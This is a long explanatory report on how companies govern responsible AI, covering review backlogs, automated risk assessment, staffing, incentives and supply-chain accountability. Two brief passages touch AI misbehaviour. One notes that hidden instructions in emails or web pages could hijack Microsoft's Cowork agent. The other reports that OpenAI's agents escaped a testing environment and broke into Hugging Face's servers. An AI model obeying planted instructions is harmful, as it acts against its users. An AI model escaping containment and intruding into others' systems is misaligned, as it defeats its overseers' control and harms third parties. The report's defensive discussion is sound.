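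One case study covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings for people who use Microsoft's office software. Its ability to act for users triggered a Sensitive Use review. Reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products, identified several risks, including that hidden instructions in an email or web page could take control of the agent. Cowork now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request gave permission. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance.

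One worry about Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, was that users leave out important facts. Someone asking about calf pain may not mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it.

Safeguards can also make a product worse. Before releasing the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft found that it sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

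These cases show that products changed during the process, but Microsoft chose which cases to publish and doesn't distinguish what the reviewers demanded from safeguards the teams had already planned. Microsoft also says that Cowork resisted attacks better, but doesn't give the test scores.

### Why the queue grows

Careful review takes time, and the number of launches can easily exceed what the reviewers can handle. The following figures are purely illustrative. A company launches 300 products or updates a month, its intake form flags 15% of them, and each flagged case takes 20 hours:

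300 × 0.15 × 20 = 900 hours of work a month

Six reviewers with 120 hours each supply 720 hours, enough for 36 of the 45 cases, so the backlog grows by nine cases a month. After a year, 108 cases are waiting, and a new one waits three months for review.

Cases would still have to wait after two more reviewers were hired, even though the resulting 960 hours would seem sufficient, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. With random arrivals and widely varying case lengths, a standard formula for queues gives an average wait of about eight days with eight reviewers and less than one day with ten. A review team therefore needs some spare capacity to be quick, and managers may see that capacity as waste.

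Some survey evidence suggests that hiring isn't the main problem. For *The AI Governance Gap* (2026), the AAA-ICDR Institute, the research arm of an American arbitration body, surveyed 500 senior legal and executive leaders. Only 6% said that adequate resources were the factor that most separates effective from ineffective AI governance, the lowest share for any answer, while 68% chose collaboration between legal, technical and business teams. By contrast, 48% of respondents in the McKinsey survey described earlier named limited resources or budget as an obstacle. The two results are compatible, since a shortage can be an obstacle without being what distinguishes good programmes from bad ones. Senior leaders may also be reluctant to blame budgets they set themselves.

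### Tiering, delegation and automation

A company that doesn't want to hire can send fewer cases to its specialists. If the intake form in the example flagged 12% of launches instead of 15%, the work would fall to exactly 720 hours and the backlog would stop growing. At 20 hours a case, fully reviewing all 2,500 of Microsoft's generative AI submissions would need about 35 such reviewers, while reviewing only the 450 Sensitive Use cases would need just over six.

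The drawback is that specialists never see the launches the form doesn't flag. Product teams fill in the form, and they may misunderstand a question or learn which answers lead to quick approval. If 2% of the 255 unflagged launches in the original example belonged in the higher tier, about five risky products a month would go out without a specialist's review. The company could recheck a random 5% of unflagged launches, or about 13 a month. That workload is manageable, but the sample would have only a one in 20 chance of including any particular mistake. Sampling can reveal that the form is faulty, but it won't stop most of the launches the form gets wrong. Microsoft says it has added quality control to its own routing, but it hasn't published an error rate.

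A company can also delegate reviews to trained people within product teams. They know the product and can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. But they work alongside the people who want to launch, and two teams may treat the same risk differently.

Software can gather documents and check for missing evidence without making any decisions. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes one such workflow tool, which brings the Standard's requirements together in one place. Meta has gone further by letting software make decisions.

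In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements. According to NPR, Meta was also considering automating assessments in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

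Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that automation could streamline reviews but that their quality would suffer if Meta automated too much. Krieger also said that Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch, and that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises.

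In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the part of the company that reviews product risks. Michel Protti, a senior compliance executive, told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual ones and produced more reliable results. The cuts show that Meta was committed to the change, but not whether automated review catches more or fewer risks. Meta could test this by having human reviewers assess a random sample of cases without seeing the software's decisions, then publishing how often they disagreed with it. How reassuring the "low-risk" limit is also depends on the questionnaire, because any risk it leaves out will appear low.

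### One charter for more than fifty businesses

Some companies leave most decisions to their divisions from the start. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. Each unit had its own data, development process and authority over AI. The head office had issued a charter of principles, and each unit was responsible for complying with it. In 2024 the company was still developing a central way to check compliance.

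The study ran from June 2024 to May 2025. Researchers from Stanford and the company examined selected AI systems against nine topics, including fairness, privacy and accountability. They began with interviews, then switched to written answers followed by shorter interviews so that more people could take part. They also read internal documents and used a standard model card to record how the systems worked.

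Most of the central guidance was advisory, and it lacked detail and enforcement. Its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone in the unit championed it. Some units tested fairness as part of normal model evaluation, while others looked only at performance. The company had provided tools for fairness and explanations, but teams didn't know which metrics mattered for their product.

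Organisations often had no single route for escalating high-risk projects. When something went wrong after release, a unit might deal with it and never tell other units. Suppose one subsidiary of a bank discovers that its chatbot gives worse advice to customers who write in dialect. Without a shared record, another subsidiary could later launch a chatbot with the same fault.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a compromise in which the head office would set minimum requirements for everyone, including standard documents, a checklist for finding high-risk uses and clear roles. A central team would supply tools and training, and the units would test and monitor their own systems. This avoids sending every case to one committee, which the researchers expect would become a bottleneck.

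The proposal is sensible but untested. It leaves enforcement unclear because it recommends a compulsory minimum but also tells companies to "prioritize visibility over control". If head office sees a unit skipping its fairness test, it still needs the power to stop the launch.

The study has other limits. The company chose the systems, prioritising risky or widely used ones, and the researchers saw neither code nor data. Five of the nine authors work at LVMH, the luxury group. The team presented the work to staff as a learning exercise rather than an audit. This probably made people more candid, but it means nobody verified how the systems performed.

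### Review boards

At the centralised end, a standing committee decides on individual systems. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people in technical roles in companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. The study found well-developed model governance in finance and extensive use of committees like review boards in health care. Both sectors had long experience of formal checks before they adopted modern AI. In 2011, for example, US regulators told banks that people independent of a model's developers should check it.

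The researchers conclude that review boards are among the more effective internal approaches. Support from leaders and a link to existing compliance processes seemed to matter most for success, and the main difficulty was tension with financial goals. The researchers also say that institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, are not sufficient for AI, because they may never see a product that its developers don't consider research.

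Seventeen interviews can show how review boards work but not how much harm the boards prevent, since no one compared similar products with and without a board. A board's value depends on whether its members can refuse a launch without risking their jobs.

### When a team skips the review

Internal review can't affect a product that is released without it. In a survey published in September, EY (2026) found that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the main results from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Almost all the companies (98%) had a formal AI governance policy, but 47% of respondents said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Of the 91% of companies testing or using AI agents, about half had not updated their governance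 to cover them.

The 47% figure doesn't measure how often companies skip reviews, because a company counts even if it did so for only one urgent launch. The figure could also understate how many companies have skipped a review, since Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes these respondents as knowing about a bypass, and others may not have heard of one at their company. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

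Among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely reports that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This is encouraging, but the 92% is a share of companies, and the share of reviews that found a problem is probably lower. If each review had only a 20% chance of finding a problem, a company with ten reviews would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. The problems may also range from a missing document to a dangerous fault.

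EY sells assurance and risk consulting, and its *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises a service for strengthening AI accountability. It therefore has a commercial interest in both main findings, that companies skip their controls and that formal reviews find problems, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

Other surveys find weak control at the point of release. In the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey, 72% of organisations applied governance during development and testing, but only 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy. A poll of technology companies by EY (2026) found that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, and that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive checks.

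### What delay costs and what review changes

Product teams have a fair complaint about delay. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 senior decision-makers at large organisations by OneTrust, which sells governance software. Of those surveyed, 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project in the past year. Like EY's 47%, this figure counts one occurrence the same as twenty. It also doesn't distinguish needless waiting from time spent fixing a dangerous product.

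Delay can hurt customers as well as profits. In the example at the start, a higher error rate led a lender to wrongly refuse 400 more creditworthy members of a minority each year. If a corrected model then waits three months for review, about 100 more of them miss out on a loan. Reviewers could reduce this harm by reviewing urgent corrections first.

Slow reviews can also lead employees to bypass them. In the OneTrust survey, 33% of respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. An employee who pastes customers' records into a public chatbot may create a bigger risk than the product waiting for approval. Stricter review can therefore make a company less safe if the reviewers can't keep up.

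The evidence that review changes decisions is more direct but incomplete. Microsoft describes products that gained safeguards, and EY's respondents say reviews altered deployments. No study reviewed here measures how much harm those changes prevented or compares it with the losses from delay. Still, a borrower can lose a home when a launch goes wrong, while most delays cost a company some weeks of revenue. The case for a specialist review seems much stronger than the case against it for systems that affect loans, health or jobs, but a 20-hour review is hard to justify for a tool that sorts post.

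A company could test its review process by recording how long each case waits and what the review changes. Neely suggests asking when a review last altered a deployment decision. If none ever has, the reviewers probably lack the time, information or authority to find fault, though the products may all be excellent. A process that changes nearly every product is also a bad sign, because it suggests that teams don't learn the requirements until the end of development.

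Some of the delay comes from involving reviewers too late. A senior lawyer at a pharmaceutical company told the AAA-ICDR Institute that the digital team is often "70% of the way" through planning a system before the lawyers join. The lawyers then have to find the gaps when changes are expensive. Microsoft started a programme in 2025 to advise teams on new capabilities, such as agents that operate a computer, before it has a formal policy on them.

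Releasing a product in stages can also shorten the wait. Microsoft first offered Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and released it generally in June, while Copilot Health began with a limited group of American adults. The bank could offer its debt chatbot to 500 customers and have staff read every conversation. It would learn things that no test before release could show, but those customers would bear the risk, so the bank should tell them the chatbot is on trial and give them an easy way to reach a person.

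## Ownership, staffing and incentives

A trial release protects customers only if someone can stop it when it goes badly. At the bank, a data scientist may notice that the debt chatbot gives worse advice to people with poor English. But only the product manager, whose bonus may depend on launching on time, can delay the launch. The bank's principles apply to both but don't specify which of them has to act.

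### Whose job it is

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021). Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. One said that raising fairness at work led to the question "Whose job is this?"

Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated COMPAS, found out about a problem. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model that was about to be released.

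Volunteering could harm these people's careers because their employers mostly judged them on work that brought in revenue. If a manager at the bank counts only finished features, a data scientist who spends one day a week testing for fairness will look about 20% less productive than a colleague who doesn't.

*Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems, based on more recent interviews with nine practitioners and two academics in Switzerland in 2024. The researchers found that companies usually spread responsibility across legal, IT and digital-responsibility staff, with little involvement from top management. Cost was the problem mentioned most often, and many companies had no separate budget for responsible AI. Several interviewees worked for firms that sell advice on AI ethics or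 compliance, so they had an interest in saying that companies spend too little. However, advisers also see inside more companies than most employees do.

One remedy is to name a responsible person for each important project. MIT Sloan ME's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, which draws on more than 20 interviews, describes a financial firm that did this. Its head of AI governance said that "if it's everyone's job, it's no one's job". Teams there began to raise ethical problems earlier, according to the article, which gives no figures.

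A named person still needs some power over the launch. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups recommended a veto that no other consideration could override. But someone who takes the blame for every harm, and gets no credit for a useful product, will probably say no too often. The bank could instead let the named person stop a launch until a senior executive overrules them in writing, which would make the executive answerable for the result.

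### Why launches usually win

People inside companies seldom resist responsible AI openly. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, but the help often stopped when giving it threatened a deadline.

Product managers controlled the time and money, so if a dataset turned out to be biased, the ethics staff might have to persuade the product team to pay for new labels. Company leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. Teams often asked for ethical advice only after training the model, but interviewees had better experiences when they joined projects at the design stage.

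The way companies measure success made this worse. One interviewee had been an intern at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. The intern's team proposed slowing down parts of the product to make it more responsible, but had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. The intern never saw evidence of this. The cost of slowing a product appears in the next quarter's figures, but prevented harm is much harder to count.

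Frequent reorganisations were another obstacle. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff had little formal authority and got things done through colleagues who trusted them, so each reorganisation could undo months of work.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Six people are too few to represent the industry, but some of these teams are evidently not well known within their own companies.

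The researchers call the overall pattern decoupling, in which a company's policies, daily practices and results diverge. It can lead to symbolic compliance, where a company writes documents and sets up committees without changing any decisions. The staff in the study still changed some products, but their success depended heavily on whom they knew and how well they could persuade.

### The personal cost of raising a problem

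An employee who relies on persuasion also takes a personal risk by objecting. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that pressing loudly for more caution was risky because the company's process had no place for it. Another had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left after realising they might have to become a whistleblower, with no protection, if a problem came up near a launch.

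Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who often felt most obliged to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) note in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* that an engineer who falls out with a manager can often move to another team, but a company may have only one responsible-AI team.

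These accounts probably miss some of the most cautious people. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. But people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews can't show how often companies punish objectors.

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An early report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026), said they were accused of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI-safety organisation. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI publicly called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive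 information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details.

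Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers wrote in a joint letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

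OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. The researchers' worry about open disagreement is plausible either way. An employee briefing an outside evaluator doesn't know what the three did wrong, so the safest course for that employee is to tell the evaluator less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may share with evaluators and whom they should ask when unsure.

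### More specialists, but still a low priority

Companies have created many more responsible-AI jobs since Rakova's interviews. Deng and colleagues find that studies since 2023 describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, whereas earlier studies mostly describe individual advocates who improvised. Documenting a model's performance well now counts towards some employees' performance targets.

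Yet more than 120 of their 161 studies, including some from 2024 and 2025, describe this work as a low priority. Both findings can be true. For example, if a company doubles its responsible-AI staff from five to ten while the number of people building AI grows from 200 to 800, each specialist covers 80 developers instead of 40.

Teams are especially short of designers, policy staff and people who work with users. Companies tend to assign engineers to the main product first, which leaves few people to test for fairness. The product team sets the deadlines, so a fairness test that needs a month may get a week. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said they only had time for superficial bias checks.

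The people who remain often take on work outside their formal roles, which many of the studies link to burnout. Some of their co-workers avoid responsible AI and choose projects with more resources. Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of strain as early as 2019, when some interviewees' tone changed as they discussed accountability and ethical conflicts. Several had left their organisations within about a year.

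Weak training also makes this work harder. Besides the gaps in statistical knowledge described earlier, Deng and colleagues find that engineers often can't explain fairness test results to managers, while lawyers and ethicists struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. The few people who can do both end up translating for everyone else. Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that many practitioners learn on the job from mentors and coworkers. This can work well, but a company that cuts or reorganises a team may lose the people who train others.

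Start-ups have a harder time putting responsible-AI principles into practice. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small firms understood why they should check for bias but were under pressure to keep the business alive. A company with 12 employees can hardly assign one of them to work on fairness full time. Investors can add to the pressure, and one of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that a start-up has more freedom when it isn't raising money. But the same interviewee, who worked at a small hiring-technology company, said that the company would win no customers without the trust of underserved communities. A start-up whose product depends on being fair may therefore take fairness more seriously than a large firm does.

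Most of this evidence comes from people who do responsible-AI work, and staff in any department may feel that their department deserves more money. Their complaints are more convincing when they are specific, such as the complaint about running out of time for fairness checks.

### Teams that companies cut, merged and rebuilt

The number of specialist jobs has grown, but there has also been a good deal of turnover. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. Two months later, Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, was one of the researchers behind the 2019 interviews.

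In March 2023 Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, as the technology newsletter *Platformer* first reported. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into generative AI. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left, and said it would integrate the work into its wider research. The turnover continued in October 2025 with Meta's cuts to its product-risk staff, described earlier.

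As with the delegated reviews described earlier, specialists who join product groups gain early influence over a design but may lose some independence. Merging their team into those groups therefore isn't necessarily a retreat. Before the merger, the bank should decide who will set the specialists' pay and whether they can still take a concern to someone outside the product group.

Economic conditions also affect responsible-AI work. Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in mid-2023, and several said that hiring freezes had made this work easier to neglect. But cuts at one company can help advocates at another. Seven of the 16 said that bad publicity about how other firms had treated their responsible-AI teams gave their own company a reason to stand out.

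### "I don't think RAI applies to my model"

Even a well-staffed team depends on other employees to notice problems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who have no particular interest in responsible AI. The researchers began by observing meetings at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates, offered training and coached the data scientists, who mostly ignored the templates or filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns with a project, immediately said there were none.

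The researchers suspected that well-known news stories about race and gender bias had led people to think responsible AI didn't concern their own projects. So they built a system that uses a language model to write a short, surprising story about how a person's own product could cause harm. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that few people use a building's accessible lift, so it keeps postponing the repairs. The lift eventually breaks down, and the one disabled employee who relies on it is trapped for hours. The harm has nothing to do with race or gender, and the software does roughly what its designers intended.

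To test these "sticky" stories, the team recruited 29 practitioners with adverts about evaluating machine learning in general, so as not to attract only enthusiasts. Each person looked for possible harms in their own project, first without any stories and then with either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of similar length. The average results were:

| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
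| Minutes spent, first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes spent, second task (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed, first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed, second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Types of harm, first task | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| New types of harm, second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary stories, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The study's introduction says they spent ten times as long, which doesn't match these results. It also says they found about five times as many new types of harm. That is close to what the table shows, but they had found fewer types in the first task, so they had more left to find. Over both tasks, people with sticky stories found about 40% more types than people with ordinary ones (2.19 per person versus 1.54).

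The stories had little visible effect on the five participants who already cared about responsible AI, which suggests that the stories are most useful for people who don't already care about it. One participant said at first that they didn't really believe in responsible AI, but later conceded that a coding model could work worse for people who don't write in English.

A longer list of harms doesn't necessarily make a product safer. Some participants found their stories far-fetched, and nobody checked whether the harms they listed were likely. Only nine people answered a survey two months later. All six of them who had read sticky stories reported practical changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, but people who had made changes were probably more likely to reply. The bank could try such stories with little effort at the start of a project. If its product managers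 still have no time to fix the problems found, the data scientists may soon stop taking the stories seriously.

### Four ways to ask for a budget

Advocates therefore also have to persuade the executives who control time and money. Deng and colleagues find four common arguments: responsible AI can take little effort, it pays off in the long run, customers want it, and the law requires it.

The promise of low effort works best with product teams. Nine of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed said that companies are more likely to adopt easy measures. One team asked product groups to delay a launch by a fixed number of weeks and spend that time on fairness. The groups accepted this more readily because they knew when the delay would end. Another team offered less compliance paperwork to teams that could show they were already dealing with responsible AI. But the easiest measure may not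 address the main problem. The bank can add a warning to its chatbot in an afternoon, but it may need months to improve the chatbot's answers to people with poor English.

The long-term profit argument is true in some cases but hard to prove in advance. Suppose that correcting an unfair model would cost the bank £250,000. If it leaves the model alone, there is a 2% chance each year of a scandal costing £5 million, so the expected loss is:

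0.02 × £5,000,000 = £100,000 a year

The correction pays for itself in two and a half years, which is good for the bank but not for a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit. The 2% is also a guess, and a sceptical executive can easily replace it with a smaller one. Still, estimates like this can persuade executives. MIT Sloan ME describes a European insurer whose risk team modelled what would happen if the media exposed bias in its algorithms. Executives took the subject more seriously afterwards.

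Companies can be persuaded when a paying customer asks for something specific. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once companies saw that customers wanted it. But the people a system harms are often not its customers. A lender that buys a credit model can demand explanations from the supplier, while an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses has no payment to withhold from either company.

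Legal risk seems the most reliable of the four, and nearly everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned it. Companies already have lawyers and compliance staff to avoid fines, so the argument doesn't require executives to care about ethics. It works less well when the rules are unclear. Some of the Swiss companies didn't know whether they would have to follow the EU AI Act or a Swiss version, and were waiting to see what others did.

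Fear of legal trouble can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Five of Wang and colleagues' interviewees described legal pressure, real or imagined, that hindered responsible AI. One said companies worry even about weak lawsuits because these can expose embarrassing internal documents. A bank can avoid creating such a document by never measuring the gap between groups.

### Whether the profit argument backfires

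Critics object that arguing for responsible AI on grounds of profit produces only the appearance of responsibility. Deng and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2024 in which companies used fairness tools mainly for public relations or acted ethically only when it suited the business. This can happen in the bank example because the £5 million covers the cost of a scandal but not the harm to borrowers. If a £20,000 publicity campaign would halve the chance of a scandal, it would save £50,000 a year and look like a better investment than correcting the model, although borrowers would gain nothing from it.

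Defenders of the business case for responsible AI argue that nothing else secures a budget, and that a specialist who refuses on principle to talk about money may end up with no staff. Ten of Wang and colleagues' 16 interviewees said that responsible AI comes second to a useful product and financial success. One pointed out that a company needs revenue to pay the people who will solve the problem.

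The reply overstates the case, because money isn't the only thing that has worked. One chief executive became interested after attending an academic conference on fairness, two interviewees had used outside grants, and another often succeeded by appealing to colleagues' morals. But chief executives leave and grants run out, while a company's interest in profit and avoiding fines is permanent. Financial and legal arguments are therefore a sensible way to get the budget, provided the company doesn't also use them to decide what counts as success.

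Even an insincere promise to use AI responsibly can be useful. Two of the interviewees thought that a public show of responsibility could make real work on responsible AI easier, perhaps because employees can quote the promise to their managers. But this depends on someone noticing when a company breaks its promise, and outsiders often can't agree on how much a company needs to do.

A more direct approach is to reward employees for responsible behaviour. MIT Sloan ME describes a Nordic energy company that added "impact awareness" to the performance reviews of its AI and data staff, and a European telecoms firm with an award for teams that make hard ethical choices, such as shelving a promising model because it was unfair. The article doesn't report whether either company's products improved. A bank that rewarded data scientists for every fairness test would get more tests, including many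 on models nobody was worried about. It might do better to reward them for finding a serious problem early, and to give the product manager as much credit for fixing it as for launching on time.

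## Responsibility divided between suppliers and users of AI

A bank can change how it rewards its own data scientists, but not how its software suppliers reward theirs. Most AI products now come from a supply chain, a network of organisations that contribute data, models, computing power and software. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships between about 9,700 organisations. The real network is probably larger, because public documents leave out private deals and the search started from 36 large model developers.

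*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth of such supply chains as a sign of a healthy industry, because a small company can now build on a model that it could never afford to train. But a firm that buys from specialists may have to answer for a system without knowing how most of it works.

### A recruitment assistant and the firms behind it

Suppose the bank buys an assistant that reads and scores CVs, then shows recruiters the top candidates. The seller, an application developer, rents a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products are built, from a model provider. The provider hired a labelling firm, whose workers rated sample answers so the model could learn which ones people prefer. A cloud host supplies the computers. The bank, which uses the system, is the deployer.

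Contracts vary, but a typical arrangement would look like this:

| Party | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Sample answers and rating instructions | Whether its workers agree with each other | How workers apply the instructions |
| Model provider | Training data and the model | The model's general abilities and biases | The model and its built-in safeguards |
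| Cloud host | Computing load and security alerts | Reliability and security | Where and how the system runs |
| Application developer | Its own instructions to the model, and each CV's score | Rankings of invented CVs | Instructions, scoring formula and screen design |
| Bank | Who applied, who got an interview and who did well in the job | Selection rates by group | The cut-off, and whether a person reads low-scoring CVs |

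Applicants see only their own result, and usually can't tell whether software had any part in it.

Even the model's instructions can come from several firms. The provider, the developer and the bank may each add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only its own contribution. Suppose the developer's prompt tells the model to favour candidates who write concisely, and the bank's prompt tells it to ask for an explanation of any gap in employment. A parent returning to work would then lose points for giving the explanation that the bank asked for, and neither firm could discover this by reading its own prompt.

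### A bias audit that needs three firms' data

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at the bank, 800 from the ethnic majority and 200 from a minority. The assistant recommends 176 of the majority applicants, or 22%, and 24 of the minority applicants, or 12%. The bank can calculate this gap itself if enough applicants have stated their ethnicity on a separate form. An employer with a tenth as many applicants could not distinguish the same gap from chance. The developer could pool data on applicants from all its customers, but only the customers know the applicants' ethnicity.

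To find the cause, the bank needs the developer's breakdown of the scores. Suppose it shows that minority applicants lose most of their points on "clear writing", a judgement that comes directly from the foundation model. The model provider may have instructed its labellers to prefer polished English, which taught the model to mark down phrases common among people who speak English as a second language. Of the three organisations, only the provider has those instructions. A full audit therefore needs ethnicity data from the bank, scores from the developer and training records from the provider. Privacy law or commercial secrecy could block any of these exchanges.

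The developer can give less weight to writing, but it may not be able to undo what the model has learned. Hopkins and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that making an upstream model fair by one definition changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in the models built on it, even when the downstream company used a different definition. A supplier that doesn't know about the bank can therefore limit which fairness requirements the bank can meet without losing too much performance.

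Explanations also become less reliable as they pass along the chain. In one chain that Hopkins and colleagues describe, one program turns a scanned page into text, another extracts the facts, a third predicts the candidate's quality and a hiring tool uses the prediction. If the first program misreads "2012" as "2021", the hiring tool's stated reason for a rejection may be "too little experience", which describes the final step accurately but is wrong about the applicant. If each of three explanations has a 90% chance of naming the right cause, independently of the others, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³).

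### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see in its own supply chain. The bank knows the application developer and may know which model it uses, but it has probably never heard of the labelling firm. The horizon also limits what suppliers can see of users. Deng and colleagues note that the developer of a foundation model may have no access to data on real users, which the application companies hold.

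*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons why information about risks can fail to cross this horizon. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks come from the combination of two products, so they appear only once a customer uses the system. For example, the developer might adapt the foundation model with a collection of old CVs, unaware that the provider had already trained the model on them. If the developer also tests on those CVs, the assistant will look more accurate than it is.

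Even when developers could ask about risks elsewhere in the chain, many think that is somebody else's job. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often felt that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power or responsibility. Software engineers learn to build modules, which others can use without knowing how they work. This makes large systems possible, but also makes it natural to leave ethics to whoever comes before or after in the chain. An engineer who builds a text extractor can't know that someone will use it to reject job applicants, and the engineer who builds the hiring tool may assume that the extractor works equally well on every CV.

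The reasoning resembles the "many hands" problem inside a company, except that no chief executive has authority over everyone involved. There is still little interview evidence about this reasoning. Deng and colleagues found that supply chains received relatively little attention in the 161 studies they reviewed, and we can't tell from 27 interviews how common the attitude is.

Researchers disagree about how far anyone can solve the problem. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including gaps between organisations. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that people create these supply chains and can therefore design them to deal with harm. The recruitment example partly supports the second view. The bank could have asked for the score breakdown before signing the contract,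 although a breakdown can't reveal a fault that nobody in the chain has noticed.

### What model providers disclose

A customer that can't inspect a foundation model depends on what its provider chooses to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this by checking whether a company discloses each of 100 items of information about its main model. The items cover what went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One item is the instructions given to data workers, which the bank would need for its audit.

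*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. The average was about 40 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's 2026 report takes its latest scores from the 2025 edition.

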